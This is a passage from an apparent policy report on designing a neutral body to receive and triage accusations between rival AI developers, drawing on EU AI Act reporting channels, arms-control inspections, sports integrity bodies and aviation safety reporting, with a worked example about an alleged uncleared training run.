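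Under EU competition law, a company with a legitimate interest, which can include a competitor, may complain to the European Commission that another company is abusing its market power. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the EU's Court of First Instance held that the Commission need not investigate every such complaint, but must examine each one carefully and give reasons for any rejection. The complainant can challenge those reasons in court.

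### The EU AI Office's three routes

In December 2026 the EU AI Office has three separate channels for reports from outside.

The whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, is for individuals whom the European Commission describes as "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose AI models (models on which others can build many different products) or of the AI systems that the Office supervises. They can report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI notes that three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying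 information with third parties.

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches, but the Directive does not protect everyone who can use the tool. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that AI workers in the United States can also report, though the Office cannot protect them from retaliation.

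The complaints tool rests on Article 85, which gives any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement the right to complain, and requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants do not appear to need any specific interest or legal standing, so a competitor can complain. Complainants must give their names and contact details, state the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail.

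However, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers, including the duty of providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The tool covers only AI systems under the Office's direct supervision, which Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* summarises as systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. A rival could therefore use the tool to complain about A's chatbot, but not about A's failure to assess the model behind it. The Commission was still directing the public to this tool on 2 December, when a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes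 amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

The third channel covers Articles 53 to 55, but only for downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. Its legal basis is Article 89(2). Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must sign a form, explain why they qualify as downstream providers, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. They cannot complain anonymously.

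A company that complains about its own supplier takes a considerable risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the accused party can gain access to the file to defend itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an accused model provider that has received the Commission's preliminary findings can obtain the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file but may not share it with the provider. Anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission thereby agrees to this access.

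The same regulation gives the complainant much less. The Commission "may" open proceedings, but the regulation does not oblige it to do so after a complaint. If it opened them because of a downstream provider's complaint and then wants to close them without a decision, it must first let the complainant express its views. The equivalent rules for complaints about AI systems were still a draft in October, with adoption planned for the last quarter of 2026, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

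People who complain to the AI Office are therefore closer to named informants than to formal complainants, although a downstream provider has a small part of the formal role. The most either can hope for at first is probably that the Office sends the model provider a formal request for information. The Office sent its first requests on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings.

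### Where the three reports would go

The AI Office enforces the AI Act, not a private agreement between A and B. But suppose that when A started its run without clearance, it also skipped a risk assessment that the Act requires.

B's lawyers would have trouble finding a channel for Report 1. The whistleblower tool is for individuals, and the complaints tool excludes this kind of breach. B could use the downstream channel only if it had built a product on one of A's models and could connect its complaint to a model that A had already put on the EU market. The lawyers could still write an ordinary letter to the Office, but no special procedure would apply to it.

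The whistleblower tool suits the engineer who wrote Report 2, a former employee of A. The Commission's questions and answers, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), list current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of company boards as possible users. She could give her name or withhold it.

The three messages in Report 3 would also go to the whistleblower tool, the only anonymous route. If A's staff wrote them, they used the tool as intended. But an anonymous user's connection to A is hard to confirm, so one person at B could send all three. The secure inbox at least lets the Office question each sender.

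It is unclear whether an engineer at B who has never worked for A can use the tool to report A, because she is professionally connected to a model provider but not to the one she wants to report. On AIWI's broad reading, she can use it if she learned of the practices through her work. The Commission's list is narrower and may not include her. She would seem to qualify if she owned a few shares in A, even if they had nothing to do with what she knew. She could use the complaints tool under her own name, but not for a claim about A's risk assessment, which leaves her only one channel for that concern, and she may not be eligible to use it.

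### Demanding an inspection under arms-control treaties

States have dealt with allegations from rivals for longer than AI companies have, and some treaties let a rival do much more than submit information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. This is called a challenge inspection.

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and at the same time to the head of the organisation that runs the inspections. It must include the information that gave rise to its concern.
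2. The head of the organisation checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. This takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
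4. The accused state must give the inspectors access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It may cover equipment and remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The accuser may send an observer only if the accused agrees.
5. Afterwards the Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right. If there was abuse, it considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

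The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the default, so an inspection needs approval before it can begin. The accusing state must base its request on data from the treaty's own network of sensors, on technical information it lawfully gathered itself, or on both, so a spy's report alone would not be enough. The accused state has 72 hours to explain the event, and the Executive Council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Inspections may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and, with an extension, last up to 130 days, so they can be more intrusive than those for chemical weapons.

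If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also temporarily suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. A government probably cares less about the money than about those rights, and a large AI company would too.

The test-ban procedure has never operated, because the treaty is not in force. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that 44 named countries must ratify it first and that eight had not. Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. Inspectors have practised, including at a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, but no government has had to decide whether to accuse another or how to vote under this procedure.

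No member has publicly requested a challenge inspection in the nearly three decades that the chemical weapons procedure has been available. The threat of inspection could be deterring breaches, but governments have accused one another of breaches and still chosen other methods. In October 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, using a provision that requires an answer within ten days, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

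An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps the accused. In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States claimed that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. A state that demands an inspection also risks facing one in return, and must reveal some of what its intelligence services know. No state has yet requested an inspection under the Convention, so there is no evidence on how often states would make abusive requests or whether the Council would stop them.

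States have been much more willing to act as informants. Baker describes how international nuclear inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, analyse them alongside their own limited information and investigate suspect sites. Some tips from interested parties have been right and others wrong. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors visited the following year. In 2003 the United States gave inspectors documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, but the inspectors soon established that the documents were forged.

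The voting rules would be hard to apply to a handful of AI companies. If the six signatories of the White House Accord adopted the chemical weapons rule, it would take five votes to stop an inspection, since three quarters of six is four and a half. But with the accuser and the accused excluded, only four companies could vote, so even a plainly abusive request would go ahead. In the running case, A and B are the only members, so nobody could vote. Under the test-ban proportion, an inspection would need four votes out of six, and the accused could block it with the help of two others, who might have their own reasons for not wanting inspectors. A small agreement needs somebody outside the membership to decide whether an inspection goes ahead.

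### Rival teams and rival athletes

Formula 1 is a closer parallel in some ways because it has few competitors and very high stakes. Since 2021 its teams have had to keep most of their spending under an annual cap. The financial regulations let a team complain to the Cost Cap Administration about another team's compliance. This office checks the accounts for the FIA, the sport's governing body. It already holds every team's figures, so a rival's complaint can direct its attention without having to prove the case.

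In autumn 2022, before the FIA had published its first results, the heads of Mercedes and Ferrari spoke publicly about an overspend at Red Bull, whose team principal, Christian Horner, threatened legal action. The FIA then found that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 cap by £1.86 million, or 1.6%. It fined the team $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing by a tenth. The rivals were right about the breach, but they did some damage before anybody had made a finding, without any consequences for themselves.

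A team can also lodge a protest about a race or a car, which is closer to a formal accusation because the race stewards must rule on it. In 2025 a protest required a deposit of €2,000, which the team could lose if the protest failed. Red Bull lost its deposit twice that season after protesting against the Mercedes driver George Russell. Zak Brown, the chief executive of McLaren, proposed making teams put allegations against rivals in writing and back them with a substantial sum, which would count against their cost cap if they were wrong. A deduction from the cap would hurt a rich team far more than a fee, because it would leave the team less to spend on its car.

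Anti-doping rules are stricter about rivals. Article 13 of the World Anti-Doping Code lists who may appeal against a decision in a doping case, including the athlete concerned, the international federation and the World Anti-Doping Agency. According to the official comment, the list excludes athletes, and their federations, who might benefit from another competitor's disqualification. These rivals can still report what they know, as UKAD's invitation to report shows, but they cannot appeal.

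The cycling time trial at the 2004 Olympics shows the harm this can do. Tyler Hamilton of the United States won, ahead of Viatcheslav Ekimov of Russia. Hamilton's first sample showed signs of a banned blood transfusion, but the laboratory had frozen the second by mistake, so nobody could confirm the result and the case lapsed. Ekimov and the Russian Olympic Committee appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which ruled in 2006 that they had no right to do so. Hamilton admitted doping in 2011, and Ekimov received the gold medal in 2012.

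The restriction works when several neutral bodies have the power and the will to pursue a case. It also keeps athletes from spending their careers in litigation against one another. But Ekimov was right to suspect Hamilton, and the bodies that could have appealed did not. An AI agreement with a single triage body would have fewer safeguards against such inaction than anti-doping does. B would also be competing in a market, where it could not be given the benefit of an eight-year lead afterwards, as an athlete can be given a medal.

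### Open accusation for companies, confidence for individuals

One possible rule is that companies may accuse only openly and at their own cost, while individuals may inform in confidence and for free. Individuals need more protection because A can harm an engineer but usually has no such power over B, which is also the reasoning behind the Whistleblower Directive. A charge for a failed complaint would deter almost any individual, but a company can treat it as a business expense and check its evidence before filing, as drug companies do before they complain to the PMCPA. If B signs its accusations, the triage body can also count how many were sound.

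One of the rule's three weaknesses is that a public accusation would give A early warning. To prevent this, B would give its name to the triage body at once, but A would learn it only after the body had made its first checks.

Some companies are also as vulnerable as employees. A start-up whose only product runs on A's model could fail if A withdrew access. PPC Land expects the lack of anonymity to affect how often such companies use the AI Office's downstream channel. A better rule would offer confidentiality to any person or company that depends on the accused and require a signature from everyone else.

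Finally, a charge that is prohibitive for a small developer can be trivial for a large one. The test-ban treaty's suspension of rights avoids this problem, because a large company can't pay to avoid it. A company that lost the right to demand inspections for a year would have to rely on other members to act on its suspicions, so it would have a reason to save its accusations for cases it could support.

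### An accusation passed through an employee

Any rule that charges companies for accusations but lets individuals report for free gives companies a reason to report through individuals. Suppose a month's delay at A would be worth $50 million to B, and B knows its suspicion is weak. A formal accusation would have a 10% chance of causing the delay, and B would have to pay $5 million if it failed. The expected gain is $5 million and the expected cost is $4.5 million, a net gain of $0.5 million. If B instead asked an employee to send a confidential tip, the chance of causing the delay might be only 2%, but the tip would cost nothing and have an expected value of $1 million. Raising the charge for formal accusations would only make the tip more attractive.

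With these figures, if B had a 10% chance of being found out, a penalty of more than $5 million for using the employee would make the open accusation the better choice, and a penalty of more than $10 million would give the tip a negative expected value. Limiting what a tip can achieve would also change the calculation. If a tip could lead only to questions until the triage body had checked the evidence itself, the 2% would fall towards zero.

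It would be fairer to attribute an employee's report to B only if someone acting for the company asked for it, drafted it or supplied its main facts for that purpose. The previous section suggested a simpler rule, which treats every report that B knew about as B's own. Under that rule, if an engineer merely mentioned her concern to her manager, B could face a charge for a report that it neither wanted nor helped to write. Managers would then have good reason to discourage staff from reporting or to avoid hearing about their concerns. Under the fairer rule, B's knowledge alone would be a reason for the triage body to ask more questions.

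Attributing the report to B should have consequences for B, but not necessarily for the employee. If she had reasonable grounds for her report, she should keep her confidentiality and protection even though her manager suggested it. Whether to penalize her if she knew it was false is a separate question. B should have to either adopt the accusation under its own name, with the usual burdens, or state that it does not stand behind it. In either case, the triage body should still check the report's claims about A.

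Closing the formal route to companies would make this evasion more likely. At the AI Office, B has no complaints procedure for a breach of A's duties as a model provider unless it is also A's customer, but any of its staff can try the anonymous tool. A manager at B who sincerely believes that A is cutting corners might ask an employee to use it. B would have less reason to hide behind its staff if the Office let competitors supply such information under their own names, without being able to demand anything in return.

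## The neutral body that receives and sorts reports

Whether B signs an accusation or one of its engineers sends a confidential tip, the same triage body has to read the report first and decide what to do with it. In the running case, it can ask questions, refer the matter to investigators, hold the file until more information arrives, or close it.

Triage staff ask whether a claim would matter if it were true and whether anyone could check it. Investigators then use records, interviews and visits to try to establish what happened, and a panel or tribunal judges whether it broke the agreement. Staff can therefore be right to pass on a claim that turns out to be false. If the engineer in Report 2 names a cluster, a start date and a size above the limit, her claim deserves a closer look, even if investigators later find only permitted tests.

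Different people should do these jobs. Someone who has argued for investigating A may want the result to justify the investigation, and may read ambiguous computing records as evidence against A. A small body may have to consult the same technical expert more than once, but whoever sends a case forward should have no vote on the outcome.

### Neutrality between rivals

A triage body for AI developers will probably depend on them for money, expertise or both, so it can't be fully independent of them. A more useful test of neutrality is whether it treats company B's report about company A the same way it would treat A's report about B. An outside auditor could check this by swapping the companies' names in closed files and asking a reviewer who has never seen the files to sort them again. The check would work badly at first, because the reviewer could recognise almost every case, but it would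 improve as files accumulated.

The members should pay several years' fees in advance, under a contract that gives them no right to withhold money during a dispute. Otherwise, if A and B each paid half the budget, A could stop the body's work by withholding its half when a report about A arrived, without answering the allegation. In a larger agreement, fees proportional to computing budgets would seem fair, but one company might then pay 40% of the total. A cap on each member's share and a reserve covering a year's costs would reduce that company's influence.

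It would be better for outsiders without AI shares to choose the body's head, for a single fixed term. Giving every member a veto over the choice would favour candidates whom no member expects to cause trouble. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to be gentle with whoever decides on it.

Staffing the body is harder, because people who can read the log of a training run mostly learned to do so at a developer, and some will hope to go back. The body can require them to sell their shares and can keep them off cases in which a former employer is the accuser or the accused, but a small staff would soon run short of reviewers. If one of three technical reviewers came from A and another from B, only one could work on a dispute between the two companies. The body therefore needs outside experts on call. It also needs a waiting period for reviewers who leave, so that someone who has just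 read A's records can't start work at B the next month. A year on full pay might be about right, because a much longer wait would put off good candidates.

Sports bodies already collect detailed declarations from people in sensitive jobs. The International Testing Agency (ITA), a non-profit foundation in Lausanne, runs anti-doping programmes for sports federations and event organisers. It asked over 400 doping control officers, who collect samples from athletes, more than 20,000 questions about conflicts of interest in total, or about 50 each (ITA, 2025). The figures show that such a scheme is workable, but not whether the answers were accurate.

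Fewer people should have access to raw reports, which still contain identifying details, than to the rest of the file. One handler and a deputy are enough. Technical reviewers can work from a version without the author's name, and the member companies should see only yearly counts.

Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office could include a unit that advises people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. When the report is about a rival, somebody outside the body that sorts reports should give that advice. Otherwise, staff who had helped an engineer at B prepare her report would be sorting a document they had partly shaped, and A could fairly object.

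### One report at the International Testing Agency

The ITA receives reports through a set of channels called REVEAL. Suppose a massage therapist with a cycling team wants to report that a rider keeps unlabelled vials in a hotel fridge.

Under the ITA's *Proactive Reporting Policy* (2023), someone who suspects a doping violation can report it by web form, email, text message or WhatsApp. They may withhold their name, although the ITA prefers to know it. They don't have to prove anything, because establishing a violation is the job of the ITA or another anti-doping organisation. If they leave contact details, the ITA acknowledges the report in writing, normally within three days.

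Intelligence staff then assess the report for materiality, reliability, veracity and accuracy. Materiality is whether the report would matter. A report about a rider's vials would matter, for example, but not one about his bad temper. Reliability concerns the source, veracity is whether the account is truthful, and accuracy is whether the details are right. The policy doesn't define the terms, so these definitions follow ordinary usage. Staff also consider how the informant got the information. They will probably rely more on her account if she saw the vials herself than if she heard about them from someone else.

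If staff find the information relevant, reliable, accurate and actionable, they can reclassify it as "anti-doping intelligence". If something is missing, they may write back to ask her for the date, the hotel or a photograph, for instance. They then compare the intelligence with what they already hold, and might test the rider without warning, reanalyse his stored samples or open an investigation. A test is a good response to a doubtful tip because it takes an innocent rider an hour or so and can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the therapist.

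If the report doesn't give the ITA enough basis to act, the ITA either archives it, for example because it seems malicious, or keeps it for possible future use. Keeping it makes sense because a second report about the same rider could make the first one useful. But the rider may never learn that the ITA has an unproven allegation about him on file.

The ITA may share what it learned with other anti-doping organisations or the police, generally without names and with some details removed or made vaguer. It does not share the information with anyone who is a target of the allegation unless the law requires it. If the therapist had accused the cycling federation of hiding the rider's test results, the federation would therefore receive nothing, even though the ITA runs anti-doping programmes on behalf of federations. (Her confidentiality can end if the ITA establishes that she knowingly lied.)

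An AI triage body could copy most of this procedure. The main difficulty is that it would have no equivalent of the unannounced test unless members agreed in advance to supply computing records whenever it asked.

### A separate unit and an audited department

The Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) in Monaco deals with doping and corruption in international athletics. The sport's governing body, now World Athletics, set it up in 2017 after a scandal in which its former president, Lamine Diack, helped cover up Russian doping cases. A Paris court convicted him of corruption in 2020. A reporting office inside the federation would have been little help to anyone who wanted to report Diack.

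According to the AIU's *Confidential Reporting Protocol*, the unit operates independently of World Athletics and does not have to tell it who made a report. Only the unit's intelligence and investigations staff process reports. They follow steps similar to the ITA's, including acknowledging a report within three working days, and also assess whether the account is plausible. The unit passes nothing to an organisation that is the subject of an allegation, or to one whose integrity or confidentiality it doubts. If another agency needs the reporter's name and the reporter consents in writing, the unit sends the name separately from the report.

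World Athletics still pays for the unit, so the separation isn't complete, but it means federation officials have no routine way to find out who has accused them.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has kept its intelligence department in-house, but an independent supervisor from outside audits it every year and reports to WADA's director general and executive committee. In 2020 the supervisor was Jacques Antenen, who commanded the police of the Swiss canton of Vaud. WADA's *Annual audit conducted by the Independent Supervisor* (2020) describes the department's work as exceptional given its resources. The department had 12 staff, up from ten a year earlier, and Antenen wanted three more by the end of 2022.

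He also found that the official who deals with whistleblowers still had no separate, enclosed office. He had recommended one in 2019, and the department repeated the recommendation word for word. The pandemic partly caused the delay. An outside audit can uncover a practical weakness in confidentiality that no written policy would reveal, but the auditor cannot force anyone to fix it.

WADA publishes only the audit's conclusions, and only after its executive committee has approved the report. Sports bodies and governments, which the department may have to investigate, hold most of the committee's seats. The auditor of an AI triage body should remove details that could identify reporters or reveal trade secrets, then publish without needing approval from A, B or the body's head.

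A department can also be independent and still not receive the important cases. WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation Report* (2024), which followed up a review of WADA's work, recommended an interim process for getting high-risk cases to the intelligence department. The review came after accusations that WADA had favoured China. In The Express Tribune's *Political interference 'frustrating' for WADA* (2025), the department's director, Gunter Younger, estimates that politics accounts for 80% of his work, up from about 20% when he started. This is one official's impression, and he has an interest in how outsiders see the dispute, but a body that handles accusations between the largest AI companies should expect similar pressure.

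Staff may also misjudge how safe their own channel feels to the people who might use it. Cook (2024), in *An Ethical Analysis of the Use of Intelligence and Investigations*, interviewed 15 officers of sports integrity organisations and five athlete representatives. The officers thought that people who reported were protected, while the athlete representatives worried that they were not. The sample is small, but an AI triage body could easily ask engineers at the member companies every year whether they think people who report are protected.

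### Rules from public authorities

The Whistleblower Directive also sets rules for how member states' authorities receive reports from outside. Article 11 requires independent and autonomous channels with adequate resources. The authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Article 12 requires the authority to keep unauthorised staff out of the reports, store them durably and train the people who handle them. Under Article 13 it must explain on its website how it treats reports, what protection reporters have and what follow-up they can expect.

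Three months would be too slow for the running case, because A might have finished its training run by then. The Directive's rules on closing reports are more useful. Member states may let authorities close a report of a clearly minor breach after assessing it, and close repetitive reports that add no meaningful new information to a matter they have already concluded. The authority must tell the reporter why. Under these rules, the triage body could not dismiss the anonymous messages in Report 3 merely because they repeat Report 1, since it has not reached a conclusion about A's run. It could dismiss a repeated claim if B sent it again a month after the body had examined and closed it.

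American aviation goes further and gives the reports to an agency that has no power to punish. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

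At least two NASA analysts read each report. If it reveals a hazard, they can alert the FAA without saying who reported it. They remove identifying details before the report goes into a public database, and send the pilot back the part of the form that identifies her. However, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities. The FAA pays for much of the system but does not see the raw reports, which shows that a body can protect its sources from the organisation that funds it.

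NASA's reporting system for pilots is better suited to learning about hazards than to enforcing rules. Pilots mostly report their own errors and those of people around them, and the FAA can act on a hazard without knowing who made the mistake. A triage body that removed the accused company's name from a competitor's letter would have nothing left to examine. It can adopt only NASA's practice of separating the office that knows who sent a report from the office that can punish.

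The EU's AI Act puts independent experts between outside information and the regulator. Article 68 creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The EU AI Office must manage any conflicts of interest among them. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for having systemic risk. The alert must include reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point at the provider. The Commission may then request information or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to.

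A rival could send information to the panel, but the rival's suspicion would reach the Office as an alert only if the experts found it convincing and adopted it as their own. This helps guard against malicious reports, but it takes time. Because the panel deals with risks from models, it also might not issue an alert about a run that broke a private promise but created no obvious danger.

### Large numbers of reports

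The SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in the financial year that ended in September 2026. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives about 27,000 for 2025, 24,000 for 2024 and 18,000 for 2023.

These totals overstate the number of people reporting. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), two individuals sent about 12,000 of that year's tips, or 44%, and had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* reports that the same two sent about 7,000 tips in 2023, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Almost all the growth from 2023 to 2024 therefore came from two people. Without them, the 2025 total would be roughly 15,000, which suggests that reporting by everyone else increased that year.

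The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five in 2025. The rule protects the staff who decide on awards, but it would do little to deter B, which wants to delay A by a month and has no interest in an award.

Plausible reports are also becoming easier to produce. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence. The SEC's total does not yet show a surge.

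If 40 people, the middle of the range that Beri and Baker cite, sorted all the SEC's tips, each would handle two to three per working day. At that rate, a triage body with three analysts would handle about eight a day, and a thousand reports about A sent over a weekend would take them roughly six months. They could skim most of the reports much faster, but a competent rival would vary the reports and include some accurate details.

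A might also want to flood the office. If it suspected that one of its engineers had reported the run, it could send hundreds of vague messages about itself and B, and hope that the engineer's report would stay unread until the run was over.

The body can defend itself against a flood of reports by opening one file for each alleged event, however many people report it. A hundred messages about a run on A's main cluster would lead to one set of questions. Staff should sort the files by how serious and how checkable the claims are, since handling them in order of arrival would reward whoever sent the most first. The Directive similarly lets member states give priority to serious breaches when many reports arrive. Staff should also read a random sample of the low-priority files every week, in case the sorting has missed something important.

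Grouping does not help if B sends 50 different claims about A, each of which would justify a question. Answering the questions one at a time could be more work for A's staff than an inspection. The body should combine its questions into a single request and refuse to send another for some weeks unless a new claim is clearly more serious.

A single real case can also take up all of a small office's time. When Antenen audited WADA's intelligence department in 2020, its investigators were occupied with six major issues. One of these, concerning data from the Moscow laboratory, accounted for about 300 cases. He warned against judging the department by the number of files it processed. The same warning applies to a triage body, because its staff could improve their figures by closing difficult reports quickly.

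### What the accused developer is owed

At this stage nobody has found that A did anything wrong, and the body may be about to close the file. A still has an interest in knowing about the allegation in time to answer it, answering it properly, and keeping its secrets from B.

If the body told A about every report on arrival, A would hear many claims that lead nowhere and could use each one to guess who had been talking. If it told A nothing until investigators arrived, A might spend weeks under suspicion because of a misunderstanding it could have cleared up in an afternoon. A sensible rule would require the body to tell A before it takes any step that harms A, such as sending the case to investigators or informing other members, and before it relies on a report it has kept on file. A rider in the ITA's database has no such assurance under the published policy.

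A should learn the substance of the allegation: the commitment in question, the kind of conduct and the approximate period. It is not yet entitled to see the report or learn the reporter's name. It should be able to deny the allegation, offer an innocent explanation with supporting records, and object to a staff member who has a conflict of interest. Article 22 of the Directive protects the accused's right to be heard and to see the file, but these rights matter most when an authority is moving towards a decision against the accused. A would need them in full before a panel judged the case.

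Even the wording of a question can identify somebody. If the body asks about a job that began on the main cluster on 3 November, A can look up who knew about that job. If it asks for every job above half the agreed limit in the past 60 days, A learns much less and the body gets a fuller answer.

B must not see A's answer. The Directive forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets in a report beyond what proper follow-up requires, and A's replies need the same protection. A reviewer could read the most sensitive records at A's offices and take away only notes. The body should also limit what it tells B at the end, because B could otherwise use reports to get information about A. For example, telling B that A's large job was tests of a model with a new design would let B gain commercially from a false accusation. The body could instead tell B only that it found no grounds to continue,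 which reveals that A's conduct was within the limit, something B was entitled to assume anyway.

### Early notice and lost evidence

Early notice would let a guilty A rename the job, delete logs or tell staff what to say. Late notice could harm an innocent A if the suspicion spread in the meantime, and it might waste the triage body's time. The best time to notify A depends largely on who holds the evidence. A needs only a few minutes to alter its own scheduling records, which show what its computers were doing and when. It can't easily alter a cloud company's invoices or the evaluator's diary, so the body can safely check those after A knows.

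As long as the body does nothing to A and keeps the report confidential, waiting a few days to tell an innocent A does very little harm, but evidence can disappear within an hour. This is a reason to collect the vulnerable records first and tell A immediately afterwards. The chemical weapons treaty makes a similar compromise by giving an accused state at least 12 hours' notice of inspectors, which is enough time to prepare an escort but probably not to clear out a factory.

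The members could remove much of the conflict beforehand by agreeing to keep scheduling records for a year and to send the body a cryptographic hash of each day's file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The body would learn nothing about a member's work from the hash, but could later tell whether the member had edited the records. This would not catch entries that were already false when the file was hashed. The body could also ask every member for records at irregular intervals, so that a request prompted by a report would look like any other.

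Any delay in telling A needs a limit, perhaps ten working days. The body's head could extend it only by recording a reason that the outside auditor will read. Otherwise staff may find it convenient never to tell A.

### Three possible hosts

A government office would have a public budget, legal duties of secrecy and perhaps the power to demand documents. But governments are not neutral about AI companies. They buy from some, regulate all of them and want their own country's firms to lead, so a developer from another country might reasonably refuse to send them its computing records. Even a domestic developer could worry that the office would pass its answers to tax, competition or intelligence agencies. A law could forbid the office to share information, and the NASA arrangement shows that a government can separate receiving reports from punishing people. These protections might be enough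 for an agreement among companies in one country, but they would probably not satisfy an American and a Chinese developer.

The developers could instead fund their own body, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to do for standards. They could start soon, and they know which records to ask for. But the companies would be paying their own scrutineers, and a newcomer might suspect that the founders would treat its reports less seriously than each other's. Supporters can point to the British drug industry's own PMCPA and to the AIU, which regularly pursues athletes from the sport that funds it. Their case is stronger if an outsider supervises the body, as the SEC supervises FINRA, on which the three companies modelled their plan. No agency yet has that role for AI.

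An independent non-profit would belong to neither the state nor the industry. But it would have little power, since it could not compel A to answer and a single lawsuit from a large company might bankrupt it. It would also need money, and many donors interested in AI safety have investments in AI companies or friends who run them. The members could supply both the power and the money by contract. Each would agree to produce records on request, accept a penalty for refusing, pay fixed fees in advance and cover the body's legal costs when it acts honestly. The ITA, a non-profit that works for sports federations, says it conducts its intelligence work in full autonomy from them.

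For an agreement between a few developers, possibly in different countries, the non-profit with such a contract seems the best choice. Its main remaining weakness is that A could leave the agreement and take its records with it. The contract should therefore require departing members to answer questions about their time as members. The body would also need a way to refer suspected crimes to governments, and a lawyer's opinion on whether its contacts with rival companies comply with competition law.

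### Report 1 at the triage body

Suppose A and B have set up such a body, and the letter from B's lawyers arrives on a Monday. The periods below are in working days.

1. On day 1 the handler acknowledges the letter, opens a file for the alleged run and adds Reports 2 and 3 to it. She excludes colleagues who have worked for A or B.
2. On day 2 she assesses the letter. It is material, because the agreement exists to prevent uncleared runs. But B's lawyers have given no date, place or source, so there is nothing to check. She asks B how it knows, whether it has documents, and whether anyone at B helped with any other report about A.
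3. On day 5 B replies that an engineer who recently joined from A heard about the run from a former colleague. The handler now knows that Reports 1 and 2 may rest on the same conversation.
4. On day 6 the evaluator confirms that A has not asked for clearance. This fits a secret training run, but also fits permitted tests, for which A needs no clearance. The handler sends both companies the body's usual request for a list of every job above half the limit in the past 60 days, with the scheduling records.
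5. On day 9 A's records arrive, and she checks them against the hashes. They show one very large block of computing. She then tells A the substance of the allegation and gives it three days to respond.
6. On day 12 A explains that the block consisted of tests on an existing model and lets a reviewer who has worked for neither company see the detailed logs.
7. On day 15 the body decides. If the logs show thousands of short jobs that all load the same finished model, it closes the file. If they show one long job that kept saving new versions of a model, it sends the case to investigators.

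During these three weeks, A can continue its work, and B receives none of A's records. If the body closes the file, it tells B only that it found no grounds to continue.

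## How much corroboration each step should require

The more a step could harm an innocent company, the more support an allegation needs beforehand. The handler at the triage body was right to ask A for its computing records based on a vague letter from B's lawyers, because the request burdened A very little. The same letter would not have justified sending inspectors to A's data centre.

Corroboration is evidence that supports an allegation without depending on the same source. The evaluator's diary can corroborate the engineer's claim that nobody cleared A's run, because the engineer had no part in writing the diary. The letter from B's lawyers can't corroborate her claim if they wrote it after talking to her.

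### Grading the source and the claim

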